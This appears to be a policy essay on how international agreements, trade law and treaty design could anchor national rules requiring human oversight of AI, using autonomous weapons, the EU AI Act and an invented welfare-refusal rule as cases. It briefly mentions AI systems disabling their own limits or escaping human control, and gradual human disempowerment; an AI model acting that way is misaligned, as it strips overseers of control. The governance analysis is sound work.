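In September 2026 the expert group of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed on a "set of elements" for a possible agreement on AI weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed negotiating a new protocol over 25 days in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in each of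 2027 and 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution that Løvold treats as evidence of broad support for international controls (2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

The CCW's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Halfway through, 98 states supported a legally binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the conference could not agree on a mandate to negotiate one (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia. The CCW works by consensus, so a single state's objection can block a mandate.

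The laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, so a commander who uses one must still distinguish soldiers from civilians, but they don't expressly require a person to approve each attack. The 98 states could negotiate without the objectors, as the supporters of the landmine ban did in the 1990s. But Finland, Poland and the Baltic states left the landmine treaty partly because Russia had never joined it, and a ban on autonomous weapons would face the same problem if it bound only one side of a dangerous border.

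### Two political promises

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States, Britain and France had made a similar pledge in 2022, but this was the first by the United States and China together. The statement covers the most dangerous decision a state could hand to a machine, but it doesn't define human control. A president who had six minutes to decide and relied entirely on an AI system's assessment that missiles were coming would arguably still comply.

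The statement created no inspections and no legal duty, either for Biden or for the successor who replaced him two months later, and either government can abandon it without notice. Both countries may well keep the promise, since neither leader has much to gain from handing the decision to AI. But they might have done the same without the statement, so it would be hard to credit the statement for their restraint.

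The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, has more signatories but even less force. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

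### How the commitments compare

The table scores each commitment from 0 (nothing) to 3 (strong). A high score for exit means leaving would be slow or costly for a country acting alone. The scores are rough judgements, and Article 14 and the convention are scored as if already in effect.

| Commitment | Status in December 2026 | Precision | Enforcer | Cost of breach | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
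| AI Act, Article 14 | Adopted; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | 2: lists what overseers must be able to do | 3: regulators, the Commission and the EU's court | 2: fines on companies, and on states after repeated defiance | 3: the country must leave the EU |
| GDPR, automated decisions | Applies | 2: human review, with exceptions | 3: regulators, courts and the people affected | 2: fines and damages | 3: the country must leave the EU |
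| Council of Europe convention | Not in force; one ratification | 1: "adequate" oversight | 1: a conference that receives reports | 0: no formal penalty | 1: just over three months' notice |
| Treaty on autonomous weapons | No mandate to negotiate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| US–China nuclear statement | Political statement | 1: one clear decision, but "human control" undefined | 0 | 0: no agreed penalty | 0: no notice |
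| Paris Call | Voluntary | 1: general promises | 0 | 0: no agreed penalty | 0: no notice |

The EU's two laws are much stronger anchors than the others, and the older one already gives people a right they can enforce in court. Their exit scores overstate how safe they are, because member states can change EU laws together without leaving the EU. The convention would remain a weak anchor even if every signatory ratified it.

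### Trade clauses on source code

Some trade commitments may work against AI rules. The clearest examples are bans on governments demanding source code, the human-readable instructions that programmers write to make software. The USMCA forbids governments from requiring a foreign company to give access to its source code, or to an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of selling its software. A government that breaks this rule could eventually face retaliatory tariffs.

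The ban has exceptions. A regulator or court can order a company to hand over code for a specific investigation, inspection or enforcement action, but must keep the code confidential. Governments can also invoke a general exception for measures necessary to protect life or health, although they may have to show that no milder measure would have worked. A similar ban in the CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement, covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure.

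These clauses do not stop a government from requiring a stop button or reserving a decision for a human. Inspectors can usually check compliance with such rules by testing the system. The clauses can cause difficulty when inspectors need to look inside the system, for example to confirm that it cannot disable its own limits. In *Algorithms Off-limits?* (2022), the legal scholar Kristina Irion argued that source-code clauses could obstruct outside scrutiny of algorithms. A government that demanded the code of every AI system before allowing its sale would probably breach the USMCA, because routine licensing is hard to describe as a specific investigation. The AI Act would be easier to defend because it lets regulators ask for a high-risk system's source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have found other tests and documents insufficient.

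It is also unclear whether these clauses protect a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine most of what it does. Their drafters had conventional software in mind. The United States withdrew its support for such a ban in the World Trade Organization's talks on electronic commerce in 2023, saying it needed room to regulate, and the 2024 text left the ban out.

### American trade deals and tariff threats

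The second Trump administration has put digital clauses into new trade deals. In October 2025 Malaysia agreed not to require American companies to hand over technology or source code as a condition of doing business there. It also agreed to consult the United States before signing any digital trade agreement with another country that would endanger essential American interests. This duty applies to trade agreements, not AI treaties in general, and does not give Washington a veto. Argentina promised in a framework that November not to discriminate against American digital services, and signed a full agreement in February 2026.

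A strict rule requiring human approval would affect American companies disproportionately, because many of the leading AI developers are American. American officials could therefore call the rule discriminatory in practice, even if it applied equally to every company. In a joint statement in August 2025, the EU and the United States promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", but they did not say whether the AI Act contained any, so that is also open to dispute. The Commission maintained that the EU's right to regulate technology was not up for negotiation.

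Threats may matter more than these texts, since a president can threaten tariffs without showing that anyone broke an agreement. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large digital companies. Canada dropped the tax two days later, the night before the first payments were due. That August, Trump threatened further tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries that kept digital taxes or regulations he considered unfair to American companies.

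He complained mostly about taxes, online content and competition law, not human oversight. The AI Act could still become a main target, since it covers companies that sell AI systems in the EU wherever they are based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that the Commission was preparing to weaken the Act under pressure from technology companies and the American government. EU lawmakers instead attributed the delay to missing standards, and the standards were indeed missing. The pressure and the missing standards could both have contributed, but the public record doesn't show how much the American pressure mattered.

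Canada's tax also shows why an outside anchor might help. The United States was ready to penalise Canada for keeping the tax, and no treaty partner would have penalised Canada for dropping it. An EU member under the same pressure over Article 14 could at least reply that it had no power to repeal the rule, so the United States would have to threaten the whole Union.

### Possible claims by investors

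A foreign AI company could also challenge an oversight rule through investor-state arbitration. As with other regulations, the claim would probably be weak unless the government had made the company a specific promise. Suppose a city licensed a foreign company to run driverless taxis for ten years, and the national government then required a safety driver in every car. The company could argue that the new rule had destroyed its investment, and the tribunal might award compensation.

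Technology companies have already used these treaties to challenge security rules. In 2022, for example, Huawei brought a claim against Sweden after the country's telecoms regulator excluded its equipment from 5G networks. Whether a company can sue a state depends on which treaties that state has signed. The United States has investment treaties with several eastern members of the EU, including Poland and Romania, but not with Germany or France. An American developer might get around this by investing through a subsidiary in a country that has a treaty with the state it wants to sue.

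Even a weak claim could delay other countries' rules, as Philip Morris's claims seem to have done with tobacco laws. A small country considering limits on AI autonomy might wait to see how the first case ends.

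## Designing an external anchor for national AI safeguards

As of December 2026, a government outside the EU could repeal a rule requiring human oversight of AI and face few consequences from other countries. The proposals that come closest to changing this are from researchers, and most concern the training of very powerful AI models rather than the use of AI in welfare offices or courts.

### Market access for certified states

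In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries. It would check whether each country had written the agreed safety standards into law and could enforce them, while national regulators would oversee the companies. Countries in the scheme would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries and would not sell those countries specialised chips.

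Aviation already works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each state supervises its airlines but leaves enforcement to governments. If a country falls short of the agency's standards, the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar that country's airlines from the United States. China and the EU have related policies. If a transport minister cut the safety inspectorate to save money, the national airline could therefore lose its route to New York.

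Most trade penalties depend on a partner deciding to act. Trager and colleagues would make enforcement a condition of certification, so a country that kept trading with an uncertified state would risk its own certificate. A government that wanted to spare an ally would have to get the international rules changed, whereas under most treaties it can do nothing. The weakness is that if a large market left, others might follow because they could not afford to stop trading with it. Trager and colleagues accept that the departure of a few key markets could set off such a cascade.

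The scheme is designed for powerful models, with licences for large training runs, the companies behind them and big data centres, though its designers think it could apply more broadly. Extending it to human oversight would be difficult. Border officials can see which country an airliner comes from, but not whose software helped design a car. Welfare decisions don't cross borders, so the scheme would have to penalise a country's AI exports for how its welfare offices treat people. The EU makes a similar link by tying the Philippines' duty-free access to human-rights treaties.

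### Leaving an agreement to limit AI

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, contains a full draft treaty to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead the agreement, which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and put large groups of AI chips under inspection.

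The treaty would have no end date. A member could leave only if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests, wording the draft takes from arms treaties, and it would have to give twelve months' notice. During that year it would have to remove its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment from its territory, or disable them permanently, under international supervision. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force.

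Most exit clauses let a state keep what it had, but this one would take away the equipment that made leaving worthwhile, so it would both delay exit and reduce the gain from it. But a government determined to build superintelligence might give notice and then refuse to hand over its chips. The threat of force would deter it only if the other members seemed willing to risk a war. Scher and colleagues mention alternatives that would be in place before any dispute, such as switches that let the United States and China shut off each other's chips, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences.

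*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed the exit terms of arms and environmental treaties. None specified conditions for ending the whole treaty. They dealt mainly with a state that wanted to leave before the treaty had achieved its aim. Notice periods ranged from three months in the Biological Weapons Convention to two years in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922.

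Finke recommends that an AI agreement limiting computing power last five years at first. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could withdraw over extraordinary events with four months' notice.

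The two notice periods protect different countries. Scher and colleagues want a year so that the remaining countries have time to make sure the departing state can't build dangerous AI. Finke wants to protect countries that may need to leave. In Finke's scenario, an outsider gets enough chips to catch up with the members and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of this kind so far took about four months, so under Finke's notice period, a member that gave notice when the work began would be free to respond by the time the data centre was finished. With a year's notice, the outsider would have a head start of about eight months.

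They also make different assumptions about members' power over outsiders. Scher and colleagues expect the coalition to be strong enough to suppress dangerous projects in countries outside it. Finke assumes that members can't reliably stop an outsider, and would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

Neither proposal's notice period is designed around elections, and neither is long enough to guarantee one before an exit takes effect. But Finke's reason for a short notice period mostly doesn't apply to rules on how a state treats its own citizens. Keeping humans in its welfare offices is unlikely to make a country lose an arms race, so it could more safely agree to a notice period of four or five years for such rules.

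### A welfare rule under three anchors

In an invented example, a country passes a law under which an AI system may approve applications for welfare benefits but only a human official may refuse them. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on distributing humanitarian aid, sets nearly the same limit on its system, which can queue cases for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". Five years after the law passes, a new government facing a deficit wants the country's AI system to issue refusals itself, which would save the salaries of several hundred officials.

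Suppose first that the country belongs to the EU. As *AllotNet* notes, systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits count as high-risk under the AI Act. Officials would therefore have to be able to overrule the system, but they wouldn't have to decide each case themselves. The GDPR's limit on fully automated decisions comes closer to requiring that, but a member state can pass a law lifting the limit if the law includes suitable safeguards. The new government would probably repeal the national rule and let refused applicants ask for a human review. EU law would protect that review but not the original rule. Applicants who were too ill to ask for a review, or didn't know they could, would lose the protection the national rule had given them.

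Now suppose the country is outside the EU and has a trade agreement like Britain's, but with AI oversight added to the laws that neither side may weaken. The trading partner would have to show that the repeal affected trade or investment. Automated refusals might save the treasury money but would hardly change the price of the country's exports, so the government would probably repeal the rule outright.

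The calculation would change if the negotiators dropped the trade test and made the software companies' access to the partner's market depend on their country keeping the rule. Those companies might then lobby for a welfare law they had never cared about, as American potato growers lobbied over Mexican trucks. But to protect foreign welfare applicants, the partner would have to be willing to give up software that its own businesses use.

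The last anchor is a convention without a court, like the Council of Europe's. The government would repeal the rule and tell the other members that its appeals office still provided adequate oversight. It would have no reason to withdraw. If the government's majority was small or divided, the convention could still help the opposition in parliament, as the death-penalty protocol did in the Philippine Senate.

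A more careful government could keep the law, whichever anchor applied, and cut the number of officials. A human would still make every decision, as the law requires, but an official with 280 refusals to sign in a seven-hour day would have 90 seconds for each.

### Officials who approve whatever the system proposes

Something similar happened in Poland. From 2014, job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could apply for. Clerks could change the result, but early figures suggest they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* explains that most clerks lacked the time to consider cases in detail, and that they feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. Confidence in the system's accuracy can't have been the main reason, because 44 percent of job centres told the government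 that the profiling was useless in their daily work.

Checks on officials can make this worse. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a tool that advises caseworkers on who is eligible for benefits. A participant from a civil-society group pointed out that caseworkers may be short of time and must justify any disagreement with Avola in a report that quality-control staff will check, which makes agreeing easier.

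More time might not be enough either. In an experiment by the EU Policy Lab (2025), human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They followed a discriminatory system as readily as one designed to be fair. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), however, over-reliance on automated advice appears to vary with the task, the design of the interface and who is accountable for the result.

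European data-protection law covers part of this problem. A decision still counts as fully automated if people routinely apply the system's result without any real influence on it, as the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) explains on its page *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. But someone has to prove that this is happening. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that both laws neglect the quality of oversight and the place of human overseers in an organisation.

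*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests how an inspector might find the evidence. An official who never overrides the system, or who approves cases too fast to have read them, is probably not exercising judgement. Random audits would help detect this, and officials could be required to write out their reasons in the most serious cases. An external anchor could require governments to publish the figures. But a ministry could raise its override rate by telling staff to reverse a few cases at random, so inspectors might also add deliberately wrong refusals to the queue and count how many the officials catch.

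The Financial Action Task Force, an international body that fights money laundering, judges countries' practice as well as their laws by assessing them on 11 outcomes. Trager and colleagues expect the AI organisation they propose to do something similar. Such assessments might have exposed the tenders that were rigged in the Western Balkans despite procurement laws. But they are intrusive, and many governments would refuse them unless membership brought a large benefit.

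### Rules that technology overtakes

Limits based on computing power may lose their effect within a few years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations, the level at which their draft treaty's ban begins, would take about 4 × 10²² in three years. In a little over four years it would take less than 10²², and the treaty would not require monitoring. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into more efficient methods and let the treaty's technical body update the definitions, subject to a veto by the leading members.

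The invented welfare rule would become outdated in a different way. Its drafters imagined a system that scores an application and an official who reads it. A later system might interview the applicant, gather the records and write a persuasive explanation, leaving the official with little to do except agree. It might also approve a trivial sum, or keep asking for documents until the applicant gave up, and neither would count as a refusal. A rule about refusals can therefore miss a lot. Poland's scoring system, for example, put about 30 percent of unemployed people in a group to which job centres had little to offer, without formally refusing them anything.

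### Few enforcers, and the same temptation

A country can enforce an AI agreement only if others depend on its market or on something it supplies. That leaves the United States, China, the EU and perhaps a few countries that make advanced chips or the machines that produce them. The United States and China are also home to the leading developers. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, they would be the first members of a council that must agree unanimously before inspectors can visit a suspected site, so either could block an inspection on its own territory.

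Some of the most important uses of AI would probably be exempt too. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that exemptions for defence and national security recur across the jurisdictions it covers. Trager and colleagues also exclude military AI from their scheme.

The enforcers might also lose interest just when they were needed. When the peso collapsed in 1994, the United States had no currency crisis of its own and wanted Mexico's market to stay open. With AI, the temptation to drop safeguards may grow in every country at once. As systems get cheaper and more accurate, every government, including the enforcers, has more to gain by no longer paying people to check them. A country that has automated its own welfare offices is unlikely to punish a partner for doing the same. In the earlier calculation, the gain from repeal would rise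 as the chance of enforcement fell. EU members shared an incentive of this kind when they ended their investment treaties with one another.

Domestic resistance could weaken over the same period. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have served their citizens partly because they needed taxpayers, workers and soldiers. Governments funded by oil revenue need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them. If AI came to produce most of a country's output and tax revenue, and did much of the work of its police and officials, the government would risk less by rolling back civil liberties.

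*Gradual Disempowerment* also considers rules that require human oversight or limit AI autonomy. The more economic value such rules sacrifice, the stronger the incentive to get around them, and countries that keep them may fall behind those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think these rules depend on international coordination and will mostly serve as stopgaps.

They do not discuss using treaties to bind later governments, so what follows is an inference. If they are right, repeal would carry less political risk at home, and the threat from abroad would weaken too. A government that needed fewer soldiers and taxpayers might have found the Kyiv protesters of July 2025 easier to ignore. A reformer would then do best to negotiate early, while human oversight is still a small burden and other governments still want it, and to make the penalties as automatic as possible.

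This remains speculative. Most governments still get much of their revenue from people's work and spending. The comparison with oil also has exceptions, since Norway stayed a democracy after finding oil, probably because its institutions were already strong. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a related one, points out that such accounts assume technological progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose influence. Opposition to automation could also grow if people saw more of its mistakes.

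### Locking in a mistake

Negotiating early means committing to rules before anyone knows much about how the technology will turn out. Suppose that ten years from now audits show the automated welfare system making fewer wrong refusals than officials do, while the queue for a human decision leaves applicants without money for months. The anchored rule would be hurting the people it was meant to protect, and a government that wanted to repeal it would have a good case. Finke raises a similar concern that AI agreements with no conditions for relaxing them may continue after the risks have gone.

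The usual answer is to set dates for review. The draft by Scher and colleagues provides for a conference every three years, and Finke's agreement would need a decision after five. Reviews let governments correct mistakes, but Finke warns that developers who expected an agreement to lapse could spend the time before it did preparing for a larger effort, and that everyone who wanted to influence the decision could time their lobbying to the deadline. The default therefore matters. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the limits stay in place unless the leading members agree to change them, whereas under Finke's plan they can end because governments fail to agree.

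A treaty could also specify what a rule must achieve and leave the technique open. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett 2021) recommends that certification schemes emphasise governance criteria that will stay useful and adjust the technical ones as AI changes. A welfare treaty might require that nobody go without benefits until a person with the time and authority to grant them has examined the case. That requirement would apply whatever software the ministry used, and it would cover endless requests for documents as well as formal refusals.

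But this wording would still lock in the requirement that a human decide, which may turn out to be the mistake. A broader aim, such as accurate decisions that people can understand and challenge, would leave room for a better method. However, a hostile government could more easily claim to have met it, as with the Council of Europe's "adequate" oversight. As a compromise, the treaty could state the aim, with the measurable tests in an annex that a technical body could update.

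Some reformers would prefer a clause that lets governments tighten safeguards but not loosen them. A country could then respond to new dangers without giving later governments an excuse to weaken its safeguards. But the clause would make mistakes harder to correct and, like the Repubblika ruling, might discourage governments from trying stricter rules. It also isn't always clear which rule is stricter. For example, requiring two officials to approve every refusal would protect applicants from careless decisions but might make them wait longer for any decision.

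Finke's idea of agreeing on conditions for relaxing the rule seems more promising. The treaty could allow automated refusals once independent auditors had found, for three years running, that the system wrongly refused fewer people than officials did on the same cases. A later government could then loosen the rule if it produced this evidence, but winning an election would not be enough. Finke recognises that the conditions easiest to verify may not capture the real risk, and that companies with money at stake will try to meet the conditions regardless of their purpose. Auditors could measure wrong refusals fairly well, but would find it harder to tell whether people still felt able to challenge the state.

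### Who could complain

People who are refused benefits have the strongest reason to complain, but often have little means of doing so. In Poland, unemployed people had no right to know how the system had scored them or to challenge the result. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, only member governments can bring a complaint, though the treaty would protect whistleblowers and oblige members to offer them asylum. That may work for secret data centres, because rival governments have every reason to look for them. Few governments would look for careless decisions in another country's welfare offices. An anchor for oversight rules would probably work better if individuals could complain, as they can to the Strasbourg court, or if anyone could file a petition, as under the USMCA's factory procedure.

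Applicants would also need organisations to help them. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, used freedom-of-information requests, and in one dispute a lawsuit, to obtain the job centres' interview questions and scoring rules. The state audit office found that the system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination, with single mothers, disabled people and rural residents more likely to be placed in the group that got the least help. Poland's human rights commissioner objected in RPO's *The Commissioner's application to the Constitutional Tribunal* that the law allowed the use of personal data without proper guarantees.

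The tribunal ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have decided which data the system could use. The government then decided to scrap the system by December 2019. It could have met the tribunal's objection by passing a new statute, but it had inherited the system from its opponents, and four-fifths of job centres wanted it changed. These domestic bodies succeeded without a foreign enforcer, but the government had little reason to defend the system.

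They would have a harder time against a government that was saving money with its own system. Caseworkers' unions might join them, since their members would lose jobs to automated refusals, but the unions would shrink as automated approvals reduced the staff. An external anchor could strengthen the remaining defenders by letting an ombudsman or a claimants' group take a case directly to the foreign enforcer. It would also have to protect the ombudsman's budget and appointment process, because a government that expects a complaint can appoint an ombudsman who won't file it.
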